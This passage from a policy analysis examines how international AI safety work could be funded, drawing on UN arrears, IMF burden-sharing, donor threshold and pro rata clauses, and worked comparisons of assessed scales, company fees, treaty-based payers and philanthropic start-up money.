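Some of those governments regard credits as their own money. Eugene Chen, a former UN budget official and the author of casquebleu, told PassBlue that some members feared the change would punish states that pay, reward those that don't, and make non-payment seem normal. The first fear is only partly justified, because members that pay will lose a discount but won't be billed more than their shares of the budget they approved. The fear about non-payment is harder to dismiss, since a debtor may feel less pressure if its debt does less damage. But the old rule also gave debtors credits for shortages they had caused.

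Chen criticises the change for leaving in place the main causes of the crisis, American withholding and late payment by China. Russia made a similar point about states that refuse to pay. During the negotiations, it had proposed that when a state's arrears exceeded one budget period, the UN should limit hiring of its nationals and new contracts with its companies. The adopted text includes neither limit. Under it, the UN must separately record payments that members could not make because of external financial constraints, as happened to Iran, and count those members' credits towards the blocked payments.

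Late payment also remains harmful under the new method. If a member pays its 20 on 30 December, the UN cannot use the money for work it cancelled in the summer. But because it has received the cash, it must return whatever it did not spend.

### How the IMF spreads unpaid interest

When a borrower stops paying interest, the IMF can make up the lost income by charging other members a little more. The IMF lends money that financially strong members provide, charging borrowers interest and paying interest to these creditors. Until 1986 it recovered such losses only by charging other borrowers more, according to the IMF's *Financing the Fund's Operations* (2001). Since then it has divided the losses equally between borrowers and creditors, an arrangement it calls burden-sharing.

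The IMF's *Implementation of Burden Sharing in FY 2001* describes how the IMF covers unpaid interest. After each quarter, the IMF adds up the unpaid interest. It raises the rate borrowers pay enough to bring in half of that sum, and lowers the rate creditors receive enough to save the other half. If the debtor later pays, the IMF refunds members in proportion to their contributions. If a member due a refund is behind on payments, the IMF deducts the refund from that member's debt.

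Small amounts of unpaid interest cost the other members very little. In the 2000 financial year, unpaid interest came to SDR 34 million, while outstanding loans averaged SDR 53.2 billion. Borrowers covered half of the unpaid interest, which added about 0.03 percentage points to their interest rate, or roughly SDR 320,000 for a country that owed SDR 1 billion. By the end of that year, SDR 1,776 million in interest had gone unpaid when due. Debtors had since paid SDR 971 million, or 55 per cent, and the IMF had refunded that money to the members who had covered it.

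Members that are neither borrowers nor creditors contribute nothing, even if they are rich. In the early 1990s the IMF considered dividing the cost according to quotas, the subscriptions that reflect each member's economic size, but its founding treaty did not permit such a levy.

The amount that burden-sharing can cover is limited because the IMF's Executive Board does not let the creditors' rate fall below 85 per cent of a reference rate based on market interest rates. At the end of 2025 the reference rate was 2.664 per cent, and creditors had SDR 106.3 billion earning interest. Borrowers match whatever creditors give up, so the yearly limit was:

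*2 × 15% × 2.664% × SDR 106.3 billion ≈ SDR 850 million*

That was about 21 per cent of the interest and other charges due over the next 12 months, according to the IMF's *Review of the Adequacy of the Fund's Precautionary Balances* (2026). Two years earlier, when interest rates were higher, the limit was SDR 1.33 billion.

Burden-sharing could not fully cover a default by the IMF's largest borrower. Argentina owed SDR 41.8 billion in January 2026, 46 per cent of all outstanding credit, according to the IMF (2026). At recent rates, its basic interest alone is about SDR 1.4 billion a year. If Argentina paid none of it, creditors could cover about SDR 425 million before reaching the limit. Unless the Board decided otherwise, the other borrowers would have to pay the rest, which would add about two percentage points to a rate of roughly 3.4 per cent. Some of them might then default too. The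 Board could instead accept a loss of income, since the IMF had SDR 27.2 billion in reserves at the end of 2025.

The IMF does not seem to be using burden-sharing now. Between May 2025 and January 2026 it paid creditors the full reference rate on average, so it was presumably deducting nothing for unpaid interest.

An inspectorate could cover unpaid dues in a similar way. If a member that owed 20 out of 100 did not pay, the others' bills would rise by a quarter. A state with dues of 10 would pay 12.5 and get 2.5 back if the debtor settled. The inspections would continue in full, and every other member would have a financial reason to press the debtor. But the debtor would still benefit fully from the inspections, so a free-rider would have even less reason to pay. The IMF can collect its members' contributions by adjusting interest rates, whereas an inspectorate would have to ask parliaments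 for more money because another government had refused to pay. Most parliaments would probably agree to cover a few small debtors, but not one that owed a fifth of the budget.

### Funds that start only when enough donors commit

Before any work begins, donors to a voluntary fund can each promise to pay only if total contributions reach a threshold, so none of them risks paying for a fund too small to be useful.

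Suppose ten states are each asked to contribute 10 to a fund of 100, and each values the fund at 15 if it starts. If the fund needs all ten pledges, a state that refuses saves 10 but loses 15, so it has no reason to free-ride. If the fund needs only eight, a state that expects the other nine to pledge can refuse and still get most of the benefit. The higher threshold therefore discourages free-riding more. But if one state values the fund at only 5, a threshold of ten lets that state block the fund or demand a concession for joining.

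The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, could not commit money to projects until donors had signed agreements for at least 50 per cent of what they had pledged at a conference in November 2014. Donors missed the target date of 30 April 2015, and the fund passed the threshold in May, when Japan signed for $1.5 billion. A single large donor can thus decide when a fund starts, even if the fund's rules don't require every donor to sign.

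The Global Environment Facility (GEF) also uses a threshold. Its donors replenish the fund every four years and may pay with promissory notes. Each donor deposits a formal commitment with the World Bank, the fund's trustee, and the agreement takes full effect only when the Bank has received enough of these commitments. A presentation by the GEF (2026) on its ninth replenishment also describes an advance contributions scheme, which lets the fund use some of the money before then. Without such a scheme, a fund might have to stop approving projects while it waited for a few parliaments to act.

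In the GEF's ninth replenishment, donors pay in four annual instalments, each due by 30 November, and may deposit a "qualified" commitment, according to the GEF (2025). A qualified commitment depends on the donor's parliament approving the money. Governments can therefore join even if they cannot legally promise several years of spending at once. But a fund can pass its threshold and then not receive the money from one of its largest donors.

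### Holding back when another donor is late

Replenishment agreements for the GEF and for the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, have also protected donors with a pro rata clause. Under this clause, if a large donor falls behind on its contributions, the others may hold back a similar proportion of their own.

Suppose a large donor promises a fund 40 and the other donors promise 60 between them, but the large donor pays only 20.

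| | Without the clause | If the others use the clause fully |
|---|---|---|
| Large donor pays | 20 | 20 |
| Others pay | 60 | 30 |
| Fund receives | 80 | 50 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 50 |

Whether the clause helps the fund depends on how much the large donor values the fund's work. Suppose the donor values each unit the fund spends at 0.5. Without the clause, withholding 20 saves the donor 20 and loses it benefits worth 10, so it withholds. With the clause, withholding 20 loses it benefits worth 25, so it pays in full and the fund receives 100.

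Now suppose a new government in the donor country values each unit at only 0.1. Even with the clause, withholding saves the donor 20 and loses it only 5 in value. It therefore withholds, and the fund loses 50 instead of the 20 it would have lost without the clause. With these numbers, the clause deters donors that value each unit above 0.4 but increases the fund's loss when a donor values units less than that.

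The clause can also let other donors that want to pay less withhold money and blame the large donor, without admitting that they are cutting their own contributions. But if the other donors all value the work highly, the large donor may doubt that they will use the clause at all.

IDA's donors faced this problem in the early 1980s. The United States took longer than agreed to pay its share of the sixth replenishment, and other donors held back in proportion under a clause that allowed them to do so. This reduced IDA's lending to poor countries, and the clause did not get Congress to pay on time. Other donors later made special contributions so that lending would depend less on when the United States paid.

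A full pro rata right would be disastrous for an organisation that runs on assessed contributions. If the UN's other members had been entitled to withhold the same share as the United States in 2025, they could all have paid nothing towards the regular budget.

A fund can limit the damage by capping how much donors may hold back. If the others in the example could withhold no more than 10 between them, the shortfall would be 30 instead of 50. But a large donor that valued each unit at 0.5 would then lose benefits worth only 15 by withholding 20, so the clause would no longer deter it. A fund could also let the others delay their payments for a year but not cancel them. The work could then recover even if the large donor never paid, although a donor that knew this would have less reason to pay on time.

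## What AI safety work costs and who pays for it now

Reserves, burden-sharing and pro rata clauses all require an organisation with a common budget, and no such organisation exists for AI safety work whose results serve many states. A few governments, companies and charities separately fund most of this work, and most of them could stop without owing the others anything.

Curl's 2024 estimates give a rough idea of what a common budget would have to cover. He grouped 20 international organisations by function and used their annual budgets to estimate what an AI organisation with each function might cost. The table matches his functions to five kinds of AI safety work.

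| Work | Who benefits | Closest function in Curl's list | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Anyone who reads the results | Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Model testing | The model's users, its developer and governments that see the results | Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Safety research | Developers first, then everyone their models affect | Joint research | $1–10 billion |
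| Verification | States that accept limits and want proof that others do too | Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Poorer states' participation | Those states, and others that need their incident reports | Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies, and the top of each of his cost ranges is ten times the bottom. Existing budgets match his ranges least closely for research and for poorer states, because the research range covers laboratories with huge computing bills and the range for poorer states covers programmes that spread the benefits of AI as well as protection from its risks. He also allows $100 million to $1 billion for managing systemic risks and responding to crises, such as a large cyberattack.

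### Scientific reports

An assessment can be cheap if experts work unpaid. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on volunteer authors and has a budget of about $10 million a year. Curl doubts that this would work for AI. The climate panel publishes a report every five to seven years, but AI changes so fast that an equivalent body would have to report more often and pay its experts.

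The International AI Safety Report has appeared about once a year, with the second edition published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The British government provides the secretariat, so it pays staff costs for a report that everyone, including other governments, can read for free.

Any unpaid time the experts give is an in-kind contribution. If 100 experts each gave 20 days worth $800 a day, they would contribute $1.6 million that would not appear in any government's accounts.

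The UN has a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025, together with a regular dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, although the United States voted against them. UN staff support both bodies, and assessed contributions pay for many of those staff. The United States therefore owes part of the cost of a panel it opposed, and its unpaid dues could disrupt the panel's work.

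In September 2026 Guterres urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. If they do, their employers will probably pay some of the cost.

### Testing models

Several governments have set up national institutes that test advanced AI models. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, has given its funding as £66 million a year, or roughly $87 million at the exchange rate Curl uses. Curl's own figure for the institute's budget, £100 million (about $132 million), is the start-up money the government announced for its predecessor in 2023. The American institute had $10 million in 2024, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own.

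On these figures Britain spends almost nine times as much as the United States did, although most of the leading developers are American. The comparison is rough, since the figures are from different years and other American agencies also work on AI security. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* notes that Britain has no major AI developer but wants a leading role in evaluating AI systems and managing their risks. Such a role is a private benefit of the kind in Sandler's joint product model, and it may explain British spending better than the size of its economy does.

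The institutes also cooperate through an international network, which began in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. Each government funds its own institute and decides how much to spend. The institutes mostly cooperate by sharing methods and expertise and running joint tests. In October 2026, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

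Sharing tests could save a lot of money. Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $1 million. If ten institutes each run it, they spend $10 million. If one runs it and the other nine each spend $100,000 checking the results, the total is $1.9 million. But each institute would prefer to be one of the nine, and if all of them wait, nobody tests the model. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may find a danger that the first missed.

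### Safety research

Curl expects research on AI risks to cost less than a full international laboratory, because researchers often need only enough computing power to test and adjust existing models. He reports that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, produces cutting-edge research and spends about $30 million a year on computing. A planned American programme to open AI resources to researchers outside industry would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

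Some funders already pool their money. Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The contributors included Canada's institute, charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million promised by OpenAI. Pooling lets a government support more research than it could afford alone, but OpenAI, which promised about a fifth of this fund, makes products that the researchers may criticise.

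Governments also make grants on their own. Canada is putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). That is a large sum for safety research, but less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion that Canada is investing in Cohere, a Canadian AI company (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Canada may earn a return on its investment in Cohere, but it will share any safety benefits from Bengio's research with other countries.

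In October 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, pledged $250 million worth of computing to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It will provide $50 million a year for five years through British cloud companies. The News International names Imperial College London, an Oxford-led laboratory and a project led by University College London among the recipients.

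The annual amount is more than the Allen Institute's whole computing bill. If one chip cost $2.50 an hour, that amount would buy 20 million hours, enough to keep about 2,300 chips running all year. The pledge would not cover researchers' salaries, so the universities still need money for those.

The value of this gift to the laboratories may also differ from its cost to Nvidia. Suppose computing time with a market price of $50 million costs $20 million to provide. Nvidia gives up $20 million if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but the full $50 million if it could have sold the time. If a laboratory given $50 million in cash would have bought less computing and hired more staff, it values the gift at less than $50 million.

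### Verification and poorer states

Verification has no comparable funders yet, because no international agreement gives inspectors a general right to check what AI developers are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is over €400 million a year, near the top of Curl's range for enforcing standards, though it pays for more than inspections.

Inspecting AI developers might be easier than nuclear inspection or much harder, depending partly on how many developers the rules cover. Curl counts about 40 companies able to build the most capable models, few enough to inspect. But rules limited to those companies could discourage new competitors, and wider rules would cover far more developers than an inspectorate could check. Inspectors could track specialised chips instead, but firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the chip supply chain, and Curl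 doubts those countries would give an international body much control over it. He thinks political resistance is a bigger obstacle than money.

Poorer states would need money mainly for their own staff and equipment. If a new institution had a budget of $200 million and used the UN scale, the invented country of 20 million people would owe about $56,000 a year in dues. A small testing office with 12 staff at $50,000 each and $400,000 of computing would cost it another $1 million, about 18 times its dues. Fifty such offices would cost $50 million a year.

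Guterres has proposed a much larger fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to help developing countries get skills, data and affordable computing power. In February 2026 he announced a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Most of the money would help countries use AI, so a government could receive a large grant and still be unable to test whether a model was safe.

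| Payer | Work | Amount | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | National spending |
| Canadian government | National safety institute | C$50 million over five years | National spending |
| Canadian government | Bengio's research | $150 million | Voluntary |
| Several governments, companies and charities | Alignment Project | £27 million | Voluntary, partly in kind |
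| Nvidia | British university research | $250 million over five years | In kind |
| UN members | Staff supporting the UN panel and dialogue | Part of the wider UN budget | Partly assessed |
| Donors not yet known | Proposed UN capacity fund | $3 billion target | Voluntary |

### Abilities that money cannot replace

Testing an advanced model takes money, computing power, skilled staff and access to the model, and a shortage of any one can make the others useless. A government with $20 million and a good team cannot fully test a model if the developer refuses to give it access.

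Only a model's developer, or a government with power over the developer, can give evaluators access to the model. National income is therefore a poor measure of ability to make this contribution. Norway is rich but has no leading AI developer, whereas a company with a fraction of Norway's income may control the model that evaluators want to test. Giving them access might take a few engineers' time and some computing, but it also risks exposing trade secrets, and that risk is harder to price.

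Skilled staff are scarce because AI companies can outbid most public bodies for them, so doubling an institute's budget may raise salaries more than it increases testing. Britain and Japan have experienced teams and could lend them. At a meeting in Paris in November, Britain's prime minister offered the expertise of Britain's institute, and Japan's prime minister cited the expertise of Japan's, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A country without such a team could benefit more from borrowing three evaluators than from receiving the money to hire them.

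A poor state can contribute less in any of these forms, but its officials may be able to report AI failures in local languages or public services that a laboratory in London would miss. They are unlikely to do so regularly if they must work in their spare time on borrowed computers.

### Is AI safety a public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 analysis by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford and other institutions, examines whether AI safety is a public good, like a stable climate. A public good benefits even those that have not paid for it, and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. A club good, such as a satellite network, also leaves as much for others, but non-payers can be excluded.

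A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good in this sense, since it protects people in every country. Companies may therefore spend too little on it. Suppose a test costs a developer 5 and would prevent expected harm of 20, of which only 2 would fall on the developer. The test is worth doing overall, but the developer loses 3 by paying for it.

Most of what produces AI safety is less of a public good than the lower risk that results. A published report is free for all to use, while secret test results are a club good that a few institutes can share. Computing time is a private good, because an hour that one team uses is unavailable to others. A regime could therefore exclude non-payers from some services, even though it could not exclude them from the benefits of lower risk.

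Blomquist and colleagues also consider a "privileged group", a set of actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do, as Big Atlantis did. A few powerful states might fund AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that suit their own interests. Blomquist and colleagues warn, though, that great powers acting without coordination may speed up the race between them and so reduce the benefit.

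A few companies and states build the most advanced AI systems and have by far the most control over the danger. Calling AI safety a "global public good" is therefore a poor guide to dividing its costs, because the label suggests that everyone shares responsibility. If a regime charged for model testing by national income alone, Moldova would help pay to test a product that an American company sells for profit. Blomquist and colleagues argue that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and their governments.

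Safety work can also make AI more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and improves the product, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for it. But sharing the technique with every country may spread capabilities that have military uses. A true public good would be open to all, and many governments would refuse to share this kind of research that widely.

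The Oxford analysis also raises the objection that safety requirements could hold back developing countries. If hospitals could use only AI systems that an accredited laboratory had tested, a country without such a laboratory might have to wait for a useful diagnostic tool or pay a foreign laboratory to approve it. Following the same rule would cost rich countries much less.

### The September appeal

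On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for control of the most advanced AI models. By then, 22 leaders had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Moldova. The United States and China did not sign.

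*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release models and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. It also urges UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels.

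The appeal does not specify who would pay for its proposals and contains no budget, fund or formula for contributions, although the capacity it requests in every region would cost far more than some of its signatories could afford. It has little need of a budget yet because it proposes only that states explore an institution, and naming a price would probably have deterred some signatories.

How members pay will largely depend on which institution the founders choose. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* reports that Stubb prefers a body within the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the plan just because it involves the UN. Members of such a body would probably pay assessed contributions on a scale like the UN's. Støre also hopes that the G7 and the G20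 will take up the subject. Neither group has a common budget, so work under either would depend on host governments and volunteers.

Karadeglija reports that President Trump told the General Assembly the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control, not the cost, so a discount on American dues probably wouldn't change his mind. However, the United States and China pledged that month to hold further talks with each other on AI safety.

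### The Paris declaration

Governments and companies signed a second declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, as signatories. Global News lists Japan among the first supporters as well. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

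The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will draw on the network of national institutes, publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. They will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

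These commitments implicitly divide some costs. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, build ways to shut the models down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers. Each signatory would presumably bear the added cost of its own tasks.

Somebody has to maintain the repository, check that results are comparable and pay independent evaluators, but the commitments that ABC Color lists do not assign these shared costs to anyone. They also include no fund for countries that cannot evaluate models themselves. The declaration is non-binding, so a signatory that withdrew its staff or closed its models to evaluators would break a promise but owe no arrears.

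The United States and China pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so a joint institution without them would lose a large part of its potential income. If every other UN member joined and the institution used the UN scale, each member's share would rise by about 72 per cent. On a budget of $200 million, the invented country's bill would rise from about $56,000 to $97,000.

That is still a small sum, and the richer members could probably cover the missing money. Access to the leading American and Chinese models would be harder to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some access under the Paris declaration even though their government did not sign it, so evaluators may be able to test models from a country that pays nothing towards the work. Evaluators would have no such promise from Google, Meta or any Chinese developer that stayed outside.

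## Designs for funding AI safety work among unequal actors

Since 2024, several authors have proposed ways to fund international AI safety work. They disagree mostly about who should pay: every member government, the two leading AI powers, AI companies or philanthropists. A hypothetical budget of $200 million a year, which falls within Curl's ranges for both model testing and verification, makes the proposals easier to compare.

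### The bill on the UN scale

If every UN member joined and the institution copied the UN scale, the United States would owe $44 million and China $40 million. The 27 members of the European Union (EU) pay 22.3 per cent of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s major donor syndrome*, so together they would owe $44.6 million. The smallest economies would owe $2,000 each.

No country on the UN's list of least developed countries would owe more than $20,000. Afghanistan, for example, would owe $10,000 because its share on the UN General Assembly's scale is 0.005 per cent. Laos left the list on 24 November 2026 (WTO, 2026), and 43 countries remain (Sanook, *ลาวหลุดพ้นประเทศ "พัฒนาน้อยที่สุด" แล้ว!*, 2026). Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave on the same day, but the Assembly let them stay until November 2029 (bdnews24, *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years*,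 2026).

Excusing all 43 would therefore cost at most $860,000 a year, or 0.43 per cent of the budget. The hypothetical country of 20 million people would pay about $240 more on its bill of $56,000. This cost is low enough for the institution to excuse these dues automatically, without judging whether 43 governments are telling the truth. An unpaid American bill would cost it at least 51 times as much as excusing all 43.

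### Curl's principles

Curl offers five principles for funding an AI organisation. The first is to charge members in line with what they gain. The second is to be flexible with members that cannot pay, but to penalise those that neither pay nor negotiate a payment plan. He suggests suspending their access to scientific reports, political meetings, model evaluations, emergency assistance or computing.

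Curl's third principle is that the organisation should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. Voluntary contributions make up over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget and 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's. He thinks independence from donors matters especially for AI, because any decision that seems to favour the United States or China will anger the other.

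Assessed contributions are less dependable than this principle implies. If the institution collected 76.7 per cent of its assessments, as the UN did for 2025, it would receive $153 million of the $200 million assessed. A cautious founder would keep the cost of the core work below $156 million, the amount left if the largest contributor pays nothing.

The fourth principle is to set formal rules for gifts that donors reserve for particular projects. Curl cites the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, who recommends a minimum number of donors per project, a cap on any one donor's share and a list of acceptable restrictions. With a cap of 25 per cent, a $10 million testing programme could take no more than $2.5 million from one company. The list might allow the company to reserve its gift for model testing, but not for testing its competitors' models.

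The fifth principle is that the organisation should earn some of its own income, for example by charging AI companies for audits. About 45 companies paying roughly $200,000 each would bring in $9 million, or 4.5 per cent of the invented budget. Curl notes that publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. If each AI company paid that much, the fees would total $99 million, about half of the budget.

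### Compulsory company fees

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares such auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another, so risky mortgage securities carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

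Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, propose instead that companies pay into a compulsory common fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees in advance and assign an evaluator to each company. It would pay the evaluator in stages as the work progressed, whatever the findings. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose the replacement.

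The fund would also hold a protected reserve for repeat tests and emergencies. Suppose it collects $60 million in fees and sets aside a tenth, or $6 million. If an evaluator finds a serious danger, the fund can use the reserve to pay a second team to check the result, and the developer cannot veto the second test.

Charging companies to fund oversight has American precedents. Listed companies pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid since 1992 for the government to review their products. Both rely on national law. An international institution cannot tax companies, so each member would have to pass its own law and hand over the money. Since most leading AI developers are American, Congress could block much of the income by not passing one.

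Some American states have begun to act without Congress. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that certifies evaluators but does not require companies to use them.

### Two payers with a veto each

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty against building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until developers can do so safely. The treaty would ban very large training runs, and inspectors would check how data centres use their chips. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

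An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and adopt the budget by consensus. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. If the two countries divided $200 million in the same ratio as their UN dues, the United States would pay $104.8 million and China $95.2 million.

Having the two states with the most control over AI pay is a sensible response to free-riding, and the Council would not depend on money from small states. But each of the two would also have a veto over the budget and the scale of contributions. If China stopped paying, the Council would lose almost half its income, and China could block any attempt to charge others instead. The article on funding sets no deadline for payment and no penalty for arrears.

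Adding members would help only a little. If Britain, France and Russia joined the Council and it used the regular-budget rates that Guterres reported, the American bill would fall to $84.7 million, but the United States and China would together still pay 81 per cent. A better safeguard would be for each Council member to deposit a year's contribution before the treaty took effect. Inspectors could then keep working for a year during a dispute among members.

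The real budget might also have to be much larger than $200 million, because the treaty would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Charging by computing power or revenue

Another possible scale would charge states according to the AI computing power they host, since the most advanced models need a lot of it. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5 per cent, according to UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, which cites the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The figures are rough and second-hand, and the article gives none for China.

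A levy on leading developers' revenue would charge companies instead of states. The table compares what each method would collect.

| Payer ($ million a year) | UN scale | Two-member Council | Computing power | Revenue levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.0 | 104.8 | 150 | 0 |
| China | 40.0 | 95.2 | Part of the remaining 40 | 0 |
| Europe (EU members on the UN scale) | 44.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
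| Each least developed country | 0.02 at most | 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Computing power is probably a better measure of how much a country adds to the danger than national income is. But basing fees on it gives governments a reason to hide chips, which are what inspectors most need to find. A country that hosted 10 per cent of the world's capacity and declared only 8 per cent would save about $4 million a year. The institution could use chip makers' sales records instead of governments' declarations, but it would still miss smuggled chips.

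The United States would also pay 75 per cent, more than three times its share on the UN scale. It is unlikely to accept this, having bargained its UN share down to 22 per cent. If the institution kept the 22 per cent ceiling, the new scale would mostly move costs from Europe to other countries with a lot of computing power, such as China.

If the leading developers earned $200 billion between them, a revenue levy of 0.1 per cent would raise the whole $200 million budget. The revenue total is invented, because the figures that circulate for privately owned developers are usually unaudited. Many are "annualised", meaning a recent month's revenue has been multiplied by 12.

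Annualised figures can overstate what a growing company has earned. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, the company earns $24 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $36 billion. A 0.1% levy would be $24 million on the first figure and $36 million on the second. A fair levy would use audited accounts for the previous year, even though these lag behind a company's growth.

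Revenue is also a poor guide to the cost of testing. A company that gives away a powerful model may earn little from it, and a search company may be unable to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. Kalkar and colleagues would base fees partly on the expected amount of evaluation work, with a sliding scale for different kinds of firms. That seems a better way to pay for tests, but a revenue levy makes more sense for shared research, which has no obvious customer.

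### Start-up money from philanthropists

In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that philanthropists start an institution without waiting for governments. A gift "in the tens of millions" of dollars would pay for 50 to 60 experts to work together for three years, mainly helping governments to write compatible AI rules. The UN could then take over. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he knows this kind of funding well but is not a neutral judge of it.

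A gift of $30 million would provide $10 million a year for three years, 5 per cent of the invented budget. That is about $180,000 a year per expert, including travel and meetings, so it would be hard to compete with AI companies for staff. The gift could pay for policy advice and perhaps a few trial evaluations, but not for an inspectorate.

Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, an American media owner, pledged to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding dues. Turner first wanted to pay off the American debt, but instead set up a foundation to support UN causes. UN officials help govern how it spends the money. This was probably the better choice, because a donor who pays a government's dues gives that government less reason to pay them itself.

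Harris and Deb accept that the institution would need checks on its funders' power and, eventually, a democratic mandate. It would also need money in its fourth year, and if governments had promised none by then, the founders would have to dismiss their staff or ask the same donors again, which would give those donors more influence. A donor could reduce this risk by releasing the last third of the gift only once governments had pledged to continue the work.

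### Benefits in return for joining

Most governments would gain from safer AI even if they stayed out of a safety agreement, so they may want something more for accepting its rules. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that leading states and companies could offer: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, or a share of the profits. They suggest that states could receive these benefits on condition that they follow safety rules.

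Suppose following the rules costs a state 3, and the lower risk is worth 2 to it whether or not it joins. The state would be better off staying out. If members also receive computing worth 4, joining leaves it better off by 1. By offering the computing, the regime deliberately creates the private benefit that Sandler's joint product model describes.

Dennis and colleagues also explain how this could fail. If companies sell the same access cheaply to everyone, the offer is worth little. Leading states may refuse to share scarce chips, and wider access could spread dangerous capabilities. A powerful donor could also threaten to cut off a poorer state over an unrelated dispute.

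Letting a government use a model over the internet is safer than giving it a copy, because the supplier can stop misuse. But the supplier can also cut off access for a bad reason, so an independent body should decide when a member has broken the rules badly enough to lose its benefits.

### A poor state without technical staff

The table applies deferral, aid, waivers and penalties to three kinds of member.

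| Tool | Poor state without staff | Middle-income state in a debt crisis | Leading AI power that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Postpones a bill it still won't be able to pay | Gives it time to find foreign currency | Gives it more time to refuse |
| Aid | Pays for the missing staff | Keeps existing staff from leaving | Has no effect |
| Waiver | Removes its smallest cost | Protects its vote while it repays | Rewards refusal |
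| Penalty | Cuts off a state that cannot respond | Deters it from breaking its plan | Works only if it loses something it cannot get elsewhere |

A least developed country with no AI specialists owes at most $20,000, which can be waived. But a 12-person testing office would cost it about $1 million a year, at least 50 times its dues. If a penalty suspended its access to other countries' test results, it would know even less about the models its hospitals and banks use.

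Aid addresses the actual shortage. An office in each of the 43 countries would cost $43 million a year, more than a fifth of the budget. If about four countries shared each office, 11 offices would cost $11 million, or 5.5 per cent of the budget. That is a serious expense, but only a quarter of the American dues.

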